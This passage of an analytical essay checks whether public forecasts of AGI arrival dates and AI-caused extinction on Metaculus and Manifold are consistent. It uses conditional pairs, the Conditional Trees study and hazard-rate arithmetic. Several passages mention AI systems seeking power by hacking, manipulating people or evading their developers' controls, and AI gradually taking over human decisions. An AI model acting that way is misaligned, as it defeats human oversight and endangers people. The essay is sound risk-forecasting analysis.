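A perfectly accurate crowd would forecast 50% for early arrival and 20% for late arrival, a steeper drop than on Metaculus. But delay doesn't change the risk in this example. If a treaty postponed AGI past 2030 in every future, the fast worlds would still be fast and there would still be 350 catastrophes, so the overall risk would stay at 35%.

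Statisticians call the kind of world a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the condition and the outcome. They write the risk if someone *makes* AGI late as P(C | do(late)), which is 35% here, and the risk if AGI simply turns out to be late as P(C | late), which is 20%. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* has a similar example about an American election. The chance of a nuclear attack is one in three if one candidate wins and one in four if the other does, although the result doesn't affect the danger.

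Confounding can distort the size of an effect even when the effect is real. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives an invented example in which a new law would raise the chance of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs the law only if the answer is 10%. Traders who understand this will put the chance of the event at 10% if the law passes, but if the president signed without waiting for the study, the chance would average 9%. AGI forecasts could be distorted in the same way if governments delay AGI only when safety research is going well. Late arrival would then be most common in the futures where delay helps most, and the low risk in those futures would exaggerate how much delay would reduce risk in others.

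The bias can also hide a benefit of delay. In a comment on the forum poll, Kokotajlo explained why his risk estimates for late arrival were higher than he had expected. He thought AGI was coming soon, so when he assumed it came 20 years later, he put some of his probability on strange futures. In one of them, a frightening accident in 2025 led to a ban on AI that held for 15 years, until North Korea built AGI. Such a world has more unused hardware and probably a faster takeoff than one where AGI was just difficult to build. He said his overall estimate of doom would have been below 50% if he had shared the researcher Ajeya Cotra's longer timelines. So two people can agree about how dangerous each kind of world is and still give different risk estimates for AGI in the 2040s, because they disagree about what would have caused the delay.

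For the same reason, the effect of delaying AGI depends on what causes the delay. An international agreement might come with shared safety standards. A war between major powers would destroy much of the trust needed for coordination. If AGI is delayed because the technology is hard, the race might be unchanged. The Metaculus forecast for the 2030s averages over all of these possibilities.

Forecasters know several remedies, but most fit AGI badly. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system in which conditional markets guide government decisions. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight argued that such markets give the wrong kind of probability for making decisions. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, mentions one known solution, which is to make some decisions at random, so that they can't be a sign of anything else, and have traders bet on what happens in those cases.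 This solution doesn't work for AGI because nobody can choose its arrival date at random.

Another option is to control for the confounder, for instance by asking about early and late AGI separately for fast and slow worlds. In the example above, this would give 60% at both dates for fast worlds and 10% at both dates for slow ones, which would show that the date has no effect. Dynomight, who describes the method, doesn't like it because it requires a list of everything that influences both the date and the danger. Controlling for the wrong thing can also hide a real effect. If extra time helps by producing better safety techniques, a question that holds safety techniques fixed would make delay look useless.

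A more promising approach is to find a cause of delay that has little to do with how dangerous AI is. Hanson has suggested something similar for elections, with markets that count only if the vote is so close that the result is nearly random. For AGI, forecasters could estimate the risk if an earthquake halts most advanced chip production for two years, and the risk if no such halt occurs. An earthquake is unrelated to how reckless developers are or how easy alignment is, so most of the difference between the two estimates would reflect the halt's effect. That difference would still be an imperfect guide to the effect of a negotiated pause, since a sudden chip shortage could raise tensions between countries competing for the remaining supply.

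## What do paired questions reveal about AI extinction forecasts?

The two earthquake forecasts would form what Metaculus calls a conditional pair, a format the site introduced in February 2023. One existing yes-or-no question, the "parent", supplies the condition, and another, the "child", supplies the outcome. In the example from Metaculus' *FAQ*, the parent is whether it will rain today and the child is whether it will rain tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed a dry day, so nobody gains or loses points on it. It scores the other forecast as it would on an ordinary question.

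Two people can agree on the chance of each event and still disagree about how the events are connected, and a pair reveals that disagreement. In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. A third factor can drive both events, as in some other pairs the post suggested, so the gap between the two answers isn't necessarily the effect of the condition. The same is true of the forecasts by arrival period. On a Metaculus pair about AI, 52 forecasters gave a 30% chance that the US will restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if they don't.

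When the child question is about human extinction, scoring gives forecasters little incentive to report what they believe. Even if the parent question resolves in 2030, the forecast on the child question stays open until 2100.

### Events that would change people's minds

A pair is useful only if the answer to the parent question would change forecasts for the child. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for good parent questions for AI extinction, which they defined as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in short-term forecasting. In interviews of about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would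 change that estimate a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for the best ideas and turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list, estimating the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. Eleven experts also answered, but each saw only a few of the questions, so no question had more than six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. Neither group was a fair sample of its profession, because the experts came mostly through the researchers' funders and contacts, and the superforecasters in the survey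 were all sceptical about AI risk.

The survey software applied the floor test to each answer and asked anyone who failed it to revise.

To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty about extinction each would remove. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This uncertainty is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. A question's score is the percentage of this uncertainty that a person expects to lose by learning the answer. A question scores zero if the event it asks about would leave the risk unchanged. It also scores zero if the event is certain to happen, because nobody would learn anything from the answer.

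One superforecaster, for example, gave a 0.5% chance of "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, meaning that AI systems keep large numbers of people from using their money, voting, moving around freely or going online. This person thought the event would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. By the rule of total probability, the risk without the event is then about 0.05%.

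| | Chance | Risk of extinction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing | – | 0.1% | 0.0114 bits |
| It happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4690 bits |
| It doesn't happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0062 bits |

The average of the last two rows, weighted by their chances, is 0.0085 bits, about 25% less than before. The question therefore scores about 25% for this person, even though they thought the event almost certainly wouldn't happen.

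The study's questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold (*p* = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some advantage was to be expected, because platform users don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. One popular Manifold question, about AI playing chess, scored 0.00 for informativeness.

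The size of the advantage depends heavily on the person in the example. The disempowerment question ranked first among the 2030 questions, with an average score of 3.55%. Without that person's 25%, the average would have been about 0.5%, and the ratio would have been roughly six instead of nine.

The group averages for the same answer are inconsistent. On average, the superforecasters gave disempowerment a 16% chance and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. Multiplying these figures makes "disempowerment and then extinction" about twice as likely as extinction, which is impossible. The researchers had checked each person's answers for this error, but averaging the chances and the multipliers separately reintroduced it.

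The two groups also disagreed about how some events would affect the risk. If the world still had no aligned AGI in 2070, the experts would raise their risk estimates by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they thought this would usually mean there was no AGI at all.

A related dispute about disempowerment arose when the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. Will Aldred, a reader, asked why experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely with such a warning shot as without one, since a scare might also push governments to act. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that this kind of event might not provoke a useful response. It added that a largely overlapping group in its earlier study, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*,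 had expected warning shots with many deaths or heavy damage to lower the risk. A forecast conditional on "a warning shot" can therefore show higher or lower risk, depending on which events the resolution criteria count as one.

### From the study to the platforms

In August 2024 the institute put its most informative questions on both platforms, hoping to compare the public's forecasts with those in the study. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which opened on 12 August, contains the extinction question, questions about four possible warning signs, and four conditional pairs that connect them.

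Few people answered these three Metaculus questions. In October 2024, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* had 12 forecasters and a community prediction of 70%. *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. It had 22 forecasters in December 2024 and 34 by October 2025. *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024) had 29 forecasters and no comments in September 2025. Its community prediction was 40% and had moved 21 percentage points in a week.

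The extinction question drew the most forecasters, rising from 44 in January 2025 to 76 in October. In January its median forecast was 1% but its mean was 19.1%, so a minority of forecasters must have given very high figures.

Manifold's versions did worse. *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* had three traders in both September 2024 and February 2025. The market with the conditional forecasts, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, had two traders in May 2026, almost two years after the launch.

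### The pair test on Manifold

That market has three complete pairs. The revenue condition requires deep-learning revenue to at least double over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, according to at least one of three market research firms. The shutdown condition requires that developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost them at least $5 million, after it has sought power in one of several listed ways, such as hacking, manipulating people or evading their controls.

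| Event | Extinction risk if it happens | Extinction risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning revenue keeps doubling to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| AI-caused disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| AI shut down for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |

All three rows are about the same outcome, so a single overall risk has to fit inside every range. The revenue pair allows anything from 5% to 13%, and the shutdown pair anything from 13% to 45%, so only 13% fits both. Each row looks reasonable alone because the more alarming event goes with the higher risk.

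An overall risk of 13% would have the strange implication that it is certain both that revenue will keep doubling and that no AI will be shut down for seeking power, because 13% is also the risk given either outcome. Even if rounding had moved every price by half a point in the direction that most weakens this implication, the chance of doubling would still have to be at least 88% and the chance of a shutdown at most 3%.

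Manifold's traders believed neither. In February 2025 they put the chance of continued doubling at 25% on the Manifold revenue market, and in May 2025 Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* stood at 66%. Using these as weights gives two overall risks:

- from the revenue pair, (0.25 × 13%) + (0.75 × 5%) = 7%
- from the shutdown pair, (0.66 × 45%) + (0.34 × 13%) ≈ 34%

The disempowerment pair fits badly with both figures for overall risk. The 7% figure is below the pair's range, and 34% is at the very top, which would make disempowerment before 2030 a certainty. Both figures are rough because the weights are about a year older than the conditional prices, but any realistic weights would produce a contradiction.

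The prices are therefore incoherent, but the traders who set them may not be. Manifold gives each condition its own price, so one trader may have set the revenue prices while thinking the overall risk was about 7%, and another may have set the shutdown prices while thinking it was about 34%. Each could be consistent while disagreeing with the other. Their disagreement would be small by the standards of this subject, given that the experts' average in the study was 67 times the superforecasters'. Alternatively, one person could have set all six prices without comparing them. In either case, with so little trading, nobody had much reason to correct the prices.

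The prices might be better evidence of how much each event matters than of the total risk. Relative to the total risk implied by each pair, the prices imply a multiplier of about 1.9 for continued doubling and about 1.3 for a shutdown. The experts' average multipliers for the same events were 1.2 and 1.4, and the superforecasters' were 2.5 and 2.4. All three sets of multipliers imply that either event would be a bad sign, but two traders hardly count as independent support for the study.

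The market has two more prices, 66% if there is an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and 4% if there is a catastrophe and the response is not insufficient. The pair test doesn't apply to these prices because both assume a catastrophe. They leave out futures without one, so the overall risk could be below 4%.

### When adding a condition raises the forecast

In a comment to Martin Randall on a Manifold market about human extinction by 2030, another user called Metaculus's extinction forecasts incompatible with each other. One of the user's examples was a pair of questions about extinction by 2100 that had the same resolution criteria, but the forecast was higher on the version with an added condition.

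That isn't a contradiction in itself. A conditional question should use the same outcome criteria as the unconditional one, and the conditional forecast should be higher if the condition is bad news.

There is a limit to how much higher it can be. Rearranging the floor rule gives

P(C | A) ≤ P(C) ÷ P(A)

An earlier comment in the same thread put Metaculus's unconditional forecast at 1.4%. If the condition had a 10% chance of being met, the conditional forecast could be as high as 14%. With a 50% chance the limit would be 2.8%, and with a 90% chance about 1.6%. The complaint includes neither the condition nor the conditional forecast, so it doesn't establish a contradiction. A conditional forecast above 1.4% would be suspicious if the condition was almost certain to be met, or if meeting it should lower the risk. It would also help to have the forecast for the case where the condition isn't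 met, which would have to be below 1.4% if the conditional forecast was above it.

A condition could also push a forecast up for psychological reasons. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

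s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Naming the parts of an event, known as unpacking, can add support without changing the event. People tend to think death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" is more likely than death from "a natural cause", although the two are the same.

Forecasters may find extinction by 2100 easier to believe when a question first describes a concrete event that could lead to it, such as an AI hacking its way out of its developers' control. If this effect, known as unpacking, is present, the two conditional forecasts in a pair, weighted by the probabilities that the condition is or isn't met, should add up to more than people's direct forecast of extinction. The excess should be larger when the condition suggests a route to disaster.

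The Manifold prices fit the second prediction. The pair of questions about revenue growth, which suggests no particular route to extinction, implies a total risk of 7%, while the pair about power-seeking implies 34%. Even the question that assumes *no* shutdown still mentions power-seeking, and its forecast is 13%, compared with 5% if revenue stops doubling. But disagreement between two traders would explain these numbers equally well. The high forecast without a shutdown could also be reasonable, because "no shutdown" includes futures in which an AI seeks power and nobody notices in time.

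The commenter's thread has another possible case, in which a market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 had a higher price than one on human extinction from *any* cause before 2030. The commenter blamed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Support theory predicts the same mistake, since naming AI as the cause adds support. However, the markets could have attracted different traders, who had little reason to be accurate about extinction.

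Better evidence comes from a follow-up in the study by McCaslin and colleagues. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction in 16 scenarios, one for each combination of four warning signs happening or not. The probabilities they gave the scenarios had to add up to 100%, and the researchers showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied. The group's estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times higher if all four signs appeared and would fall to 0.3 times its starting level if none did.

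This is a very thorough form of unpacking, and two of the seven superforecasters ended up with higher overall forecasts than in the main survey of July 2023, one rising from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues thought the increases might come from working through the scenarios or from events in the intervening months, when AI was advancing quickly. The superforecasters could also see their earlier answers, which may have discouraged the other five from changing their forecasts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to split forecasters at random, ask one group for the overall risk directly and the other for the scenarios, and compare the totals.

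## Do the timeline and catastrophe forecasts add up?

Metaculus's questions about AGI dates and human extinction have far more forecasters than those Manifold pairs, but the gap between their answers is larger. In autumn 2025, combining the forecast AGI dates with the forecast risk for each arrival period gave about a 30% chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. Forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%. An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone, so both figures could be right, but only if some people would survive almost all of these catastrophes.

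### Weighting the risks by the dates

The rule of total probability needs a risk and a weight for each arrival period. The risks here are the November 2025 figures from Metaculus, and the weights come from the late October 2025 forecast for general AI. Both questions use the same criteria for AGI, so multiplying their answers doesn't mix definitions.

The quartiles don't line up with the arrival periods, so the weights need some estimating:

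- A quarter of the probability is before October 2028 and another quarter is in the 56 months from then to June 2033. If that second quarter is spread evenly, 15 of the 56 months, or about 7 percentage points, fall before 2030. That gives 32% for AGI before 2030.
- The next quarter covers the 144 months to June 2045, and 79 of those months are before 2040. This adds about 14 points to the 50% before June 2033, for a total of 64% before 2040.
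- The last quarter is mostly guesswork. In August 2025 the crowd put 1.4% on dates after 2199, and a curve that thins out steadily from June 2045 to that point leaves about 12% after 2059 and 4% after 2099.

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Risk of existential catastrophe, if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 32% | 50% | 16.0% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 32% | 28% | 9.0% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 24% | 16% | 3.8% |
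| 2060 to 2099 | 8% | 15% | 1.2% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 4% | Not forecast, counted as zero | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% |

The guesswork has limited influence on the total. Placing each quarter of the probability as late as the quartiles allow gives the lowest possible result, and placing each as early as they allow gives the highest:

lowest: 0.25 × (50% + 28% + 16% + 0%) = 23.5%

highest: 0.25 × (50% + 50% + 28% + 16%) = 36%

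The early-2025 figures imply a slightly higher total. With round weights of 50%, 30%, 10% and 5%, which leave 5% for AGI after 2099 or never, the sum is

(0.50 × 50%) + (0.30 × 29%) + (0.10 × 12%) + (0.05 × 8%) = 35.3%

Those weights are close to the real forecast at the time. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) had a median of April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. Two months earlier, the median had been January 2032.

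The next table repeats the calculation for five timeline forecasts. The first two rows use the early-2025 risks and the other three use the November 2025 risks, so the 2026 rows show only how the total changes with newer dates.

| Timeline forecast | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040–59 | 2060–99 | Later or never | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 39% | 29% | 19% | 7% | 6% | 31% |
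| February 2025 | 48% | 30% | 13% | 5% | 4% | 35% |
| October 2025 | 32% | 32% | 24% | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| June 2026 | 30% | 41% | 19% | 6% | 4% | 30% |
| Second half of 2026 | 42% | 39% | 11% | 4% | 4% | 34% |

Shifting the median date by about two years changes the total by only about four percentage points. A much later timeline would lower it further. When elifland started the forum poll in September 2022, he gave a 9% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 38% chance of AGI after 2060 or never. Applying his probabilities to the November 2025 risks gives a total between 16% and 22%, depending on how much of the 38% is for AGI arriving before 2100.

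He had done the same sum with his own risk estimates, which fell only from 65% for the earliest period to 45% for the latest. The result was 50.45%, close to his earlier guess of about 50%, so his forecasts are consistent with each other, which the Metaculus crowd's seem not to be. Because his risk estimates vary so little between periods, using the October 2025 crowd's dates instead of his own would raise his total only to about 54%.

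No plausible timeline could bring the Metaculus total down to 1%. The lowest risk for any period is 15%, so a total that low would require the chance of AGI before 2100 to be under 7%, but the forecast implies about 96%.

### Setting the total beside the direct forecasts

The Ragnarök series provides a separate estimate of the danger from AI. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, describes the series, which he created in October 2018. It defines near-extinction as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. Multiplying three of its forecasts gives the chance that AI will cause this:

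- The chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 35% in December 2024, according to Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10% during* (2018).
- The chance that AI would be the cause, if one happened, was 36.9% in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018).
- The chance that an AI catastrophe would go as far as near-extinction was 45% on Metaculus that winter.

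The product is 5.8%, about a sixth of the 35% implied by the arrival-date risks at about the same time.

By autumn 2025 the forecast for AI as the cause had dropped to 27%, which makes the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe about 9%. The near-extinction forecast fell from 45% in early 2025 to 30% in June 2026. If it was between those values in autumn 2025, the product was between 2.8% and 4.3%.

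| Outcome, autumn 2025 | Chance | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| AGI causes an existential catastrophe | 30% | Arrival-date risks, weighted |
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | Two Ragnarök forecasts, multiplied |
| AI causes near-extinction by 2100 | 3% to 4% | Three Ragnarök forecasts, multiplied |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 | 2% | Direct forecast |
| Humans go extinct before 2100, any cause | 1% | Direct forecast |

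The lower four rows fit together fairly well. Multiplying the Ragnarök range by the 22% chance that extinction would follow such a large fall in population gives a 0.6% to 0.9% risk of extinction through AI, and jzima's question on extinction from any cause stood at 1%. The 2% on lbiii's question is a little high by comparison, but it would make sense if forecasters think an AI that kills 95% of humanity is more likely to kill everyone else than a plague or a nuclear war would be.

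The 30% figure is more than three times the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, and not far below the 35% chance of a global catastrophe from *any* cause.

The Ragnarök product isn't precise either. One set of Ragnarök forecasts put the shares at 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 21% for other causes, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 105%, even without a share for engineered pathogens. More than one kind of catastrophe could happen, but if the shares are meant to describe a single catastrophe, they are too high on average. Scaling them down would lower the product and widen the gap.

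Forecasters also disagree widely about each step. In the winter of 2024–25, the middle half of forecasts ran from 15% to 50% for a global catastrophe, from 15% to 75% for AI as its cause, and from 13% to 86% for near-extinction. Someone at the lower quartile on all three questions would get a product of 0.3%, compared with 32% for someone at the upper quartile. So some Metaculus users' catastrophe forecasts may well match the arrival-date risks, even though the typical forecast doesn't.

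### Earlier checks of the same forecasts

People have noticed this kind of mismatch for years. In 2019, Metaculus published results from the Ragnarök series that implied a 9.2% chance of near-extinction by 2100, of which AI accounted for 7.3 points. A forecaster later tried to build an overall estimate of existential risk from these numbers and found the 7.3% hard to reconcile with a separate Metaculus forecast of 2% for extinction by 2100. To get from near-extinction to extinction, the forecaster simply assumed 6% for AI, which means that more than four in five of the AI catastrophes counted in the 7.3% would kill everyone.

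In July 2025, Michael Dickens compared three sets of Metaculus forecasts in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*. The forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.3%. The Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction using the community prediction, or 3.66% using the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records. The arrival-date risks ranged from 50% down to 9.3%. Dickens thought these might be consistent with the Ragnarök figures but were "definitely not consistent" with the 0.3% extinction forecast.

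The 3.66% equals the sum of the near-extinction risks for all causes in a table that Tamay had last updated in September 2023. AI accounts for 3.39 percentage points of that sum. The sentence beneath the table still gives a total of about 1.9%, which fits the table's previous version, from June 2022.

The commenter skmmcj replied twelve days later that near-extinction and extinction are different questions. By then the extinction forecast had risen to 0.5%. According to skmmcj, multiplying a 35% chance of a global catastrophe by a 10% chance that it would kill at least 95% of people gave a 3.5% chance of near-extinction. Both forecasts could be right if about 14% (0.5 ÷ 3.5) of near-extinctions ended in extinction, though skmmcj didn't personally hold that view.

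The crowd's own forecast for that last step was 22% in November 2025. Using it instead of 14% gives 0.8% for extinction, so the reply holds up. Applying the same step to Dickens's 12.16% gives 2.7%, nine times the extinction forecast he cited. Whether the forecasts contradict each other therefore depends partly on how near-extinction is calculated. Adding up the causes gave 12.16%, while the direct question about severity gave 3.5%. Neither calculation addresses the arrival-date risks, which skmmcj didn't discuss.

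Dickens also found a clear contradiction outside the platforms. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control the AI, the median rose to 10%, although that is a narrower event.

On Manifold, the user jack made a more elaborate calculation in about 2023, to show that a 14% forecast for extinction this decade was not absurd. This was the same user who called Metaculus's extinction forecasts incompatible. The chain has five Metaculus forecasts:

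| Step | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Weak AGI by the beginning of 2027 | 50% |
| Superintelligence within three years of weak AGI | 48% |
| A bad transition to a world with superintelligence | 50% |
| An AI catastrophe that kills 10% of people goes on to kill 95% | 75% |
| Extinction, if the population falls that far | 40% |

The product is 3.6%, as jack said, and it covers only extinction by about 2030. Extinction by 2100 includes that outcome, so it can't be less likely, but Metaculus put it at 1.4%. jack thought the true product was probably higher than 3.6% because the steps are correlated. For example, an early weak AGI would make rapid progress to superintelligence more likely.

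However, the chain leaves out the probability that a bad transition kills many people. Metaculus counted the transition as good if widely held moral ideals guided the future, so a bad one could be a lasting tyranny in which hardly anyone is killed. The next forecast applies only if at least a tenth of humanity has already died. jack admitted that the two forecasts were not an exact fit. If no more than 39% of bad transitions killed that many people, the product would fall to 1.4% or less and the contradiction would disappear.

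Newer forecasts weaken jack's case further. The near-extinction step was at 30% on Metaculus in June 2026, and the extinction step was at 22% in November 2025. With these values and the first three steps unchanged, the chain gives 0.8%, just under the 1% forecast for extinction by 2100. But that leaves only about 0.2 percentage points for the seven decades after 2030 and for other causes.

In March 2024, a user called Arepo collected Metaculus forecasts as inputs for a calculator of humanity's long-term prospects. The calculator's guide lists a figure of about 48%, followed by an exclamation mark, for the chance that AGI is developed by 2100 and kills more than 95% of humans. The figure was derived from the arrival-date question, and the guide doesn't give the weights, but the total looks too high. With the risk forecasts from early 2025, reaching 48% would require about a 90% chance of AGI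 before 2030, even if AGI were otherwise certain to arrive in the 2030s. The risk forecasts may have been higher in 2024, though.

The label is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because the arrival-date question is about existential catastrophe, not deaths. The difference matters because Arepo's own list gave a 36% chance of a 10% fall in population by 2100 from any cause. The chance that AGI kills 95% of people can't be higher than 36% unless much of the killing happens after 2100.

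### Could people survive most of the catastrophes?

Even if AGI caused every extinction in the 1%, catastrophes that leave survivors would have to account for 29 of the 30 percentage points, or 97%. At the limits of the possible range, 23.5% and 36%, their share would be 96% and 97%.

The different deadlines explain little of this. The arrival-date question runs until 2125 and the extinction question only until 2100, but forecasters expected more than three quarters of the extinction risk from AI to come before 2100. Reducing the 30% by a quarter still leaves a share of about 96%.

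Survival is also a low bar, since it includes a few thousand people in bunkers. The other direct forecasts allow a stricter test:

| What the catastrophes would have to avoid | Chance of that outcome | Minimum share avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 97% |
| AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people | 2% | 93% |
| AI-caused near-extinction | 3% to 4% | 86% to 91% |
| AI-caused fall of 10% within five years | 9% | 68% |

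At least two thirds of the existential catastrophes would have to happen without AI killing a tenth of humanity in any five-year period before 2100. These shares are minimums because some of the deaths in the middle column could come from disasters that humanity later recovers from.

This is possible. AI could, for instance, gradually take over every important decision without killing anyone. The 50% forecast for a bad transition in jack's chain suggests that many Metaculus users take such outcomes seriously. The Metaculus forecasts for five years after AGI also fit this view, since they don't point to mass death.

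But it requires a very particular view of AGI. If AGI arrives before 2030, the risk of existential catastrophe is 50%. Even if all of the 1% extinction risk came from those early arrivals, the chance of extinction in those cases would be only about 3% (1% ÷ 32%). The crowd would have to think that an early AGI is as likely as not to ruin humanity's future permanently, but would leave someone alive in 94% of those catastrophes. An AI that had taken control from humans might keep them alive, but it could also kill them as a threat or destroy their environment while pursuing other goals. A forecaster who expected one in five of these catastrophes to kill everyone would need an extinction forecast of at least 6%, or somewhat less if some of the extinctions came after 2100.

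The defence therefore removes the logical contradiction between the 30% and the 1%, but it may not describe what forecasters believe.

### Could a system pass the AGI tests and be harmless?

Another defence is that Metaculus's AGI might not be the kind of AI that people worry about. Two users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over this in January 2026, after Greg Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026) called for an immediate global pause on AGI development. Colbourn argued that people usually quote the median date for AGI, but that with everyone's lives at stake, the deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which he took to be the end of 2026.

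The 10% was a reasonable reading of the forecasts. Metaculus's October 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI before October 2028, or about 8% for 2026 if the probability is spread evenly over the three years. With a 50% risk from early AGI, there would be about a 4% chance that AGI will be built in 2026 and lead to an existential catastrophe. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, put the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom from AGI at no more than 10% each, which makes the combined chance at most 1%.

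A user called fergusq objected that the tests in Metaculus's questions don't show that a system is dangerous. A company could train one neural network on SAT mathematics, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*, perhaps just for the publicity, and it might be no good at anything else. Colbourn replied that the questions require a unified system, and that passing such different tests implies general ability. He added that AGI would automate AI research and quickly improve itself into a superintelligence, which would be lethal.

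According to fergusq, neither point held, because one network trained on four tasks is a unified system and none of the tests measures the ability to do AI research. Colbourn conceded that someone could train a system specially for the tests, but said nobody seemed to have done so. He thought the best test of danger would be whether an AI could do AI research as well as the top staff at AGI companies. But by the time anyone could settle that question, it might be too late to stop.

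Writing better criteria is also hard. fergusq's example was a Metaculus question about AI that can build other AI systems. It requires a system that can create a programming system that can in turn write speech-recognition software from scratch. Some commenters thought existing models already met this condition, because they can write a short standard script and train it on public data. But the question was meant to be about self-improvement, and that kind of copying wouldn't lead to it.

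The objection is strong against Colbourn, who took the dates from one definition of AGI and the danger from another. It is weaker against the 30%, because Metaculus's arrival-date question explicitly uses the general AI criteria. Forecasters who think a system could meet those criteria and be harmless should already have given a lower risk, so the multiplication is correct if they followed the criteria.

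Forecasters may have followed the criteria when estimating the date but imagined something far more powerful when estimating the risk. In that case, the dates in the calculation are too early. If the dangerous kind of AGI comes ten years after a system passes the tests, all the weights move ten years later and the total falls from 30% to 19%. A delay of twenty years lowers it to about 15%. Delay alone can't lower it much further, because the forecast risk is 15% even for AGI in the late 21st century.

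The total could instead be higher than 30% if forecasters ignored the model car requirement when they estimated the risk, because the relevant AGI could then come earlier than the forecast dates.

The defence closes most of the gap only if many of the systems that pass are harmless and no dangerous AGI follows them. Seven traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on something like the first condition. The market resolves yes if its creator doesn't feel comfortable describing the passing system as AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still meet the criteria.

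Suppose the traders are right, the systems in that 76% carry no risk, and nothing more dangerous is ever built. The total probability of existential catastrophe would then be 24% of 30%, or about 7%. That is below the 9% forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe, so the forecasts could be consistent without most existential catastrophes leaving nine tenths of humanity alive. Some people would still have to survive in at least 86% of existential catastrophes for the probability of extinction to stay at 1%.

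## What yearly risk after AGI do the forecasts imply?

A total risk doesn't show when the danger is greatest. A 50% risk of existential catastrophe from AGI could mean a few very dangerous years followed by safety, or moderate danger every year for a century. Converting totals into yearly risks makes it easier to compare forecasts that cover different lengths of time. It also helps with probably the cleanest comparison on Metaculus, which is between two forecasts of human extinction.

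### From a total to a yearly rate

The yearly risk is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before it. Statisticians call this the hazard rate. Suppose it is the same every year, and call it *h*. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The total risk *P* is the chance of not getting through all of them:

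P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Solving for *h* gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 2% risk over five years equals a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.98^(1/5), or about 0.4%, almost the same as 2% divided by five. Division understates the yearly risk more noticeably when the total risk is large. A 50% risk over five years is 12.9% a year, not 10%, because each year's risk applies only to the futures that have survived until then. Out of 1,000 futures, a yearly risk of 12.9% ends 129 in the first year but only 74 in the fifth, leaving 500.

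The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, but a five-year total of 50% could also come from a 50% risk in the first year and none afterwards.

### Extinction within five years of AGI

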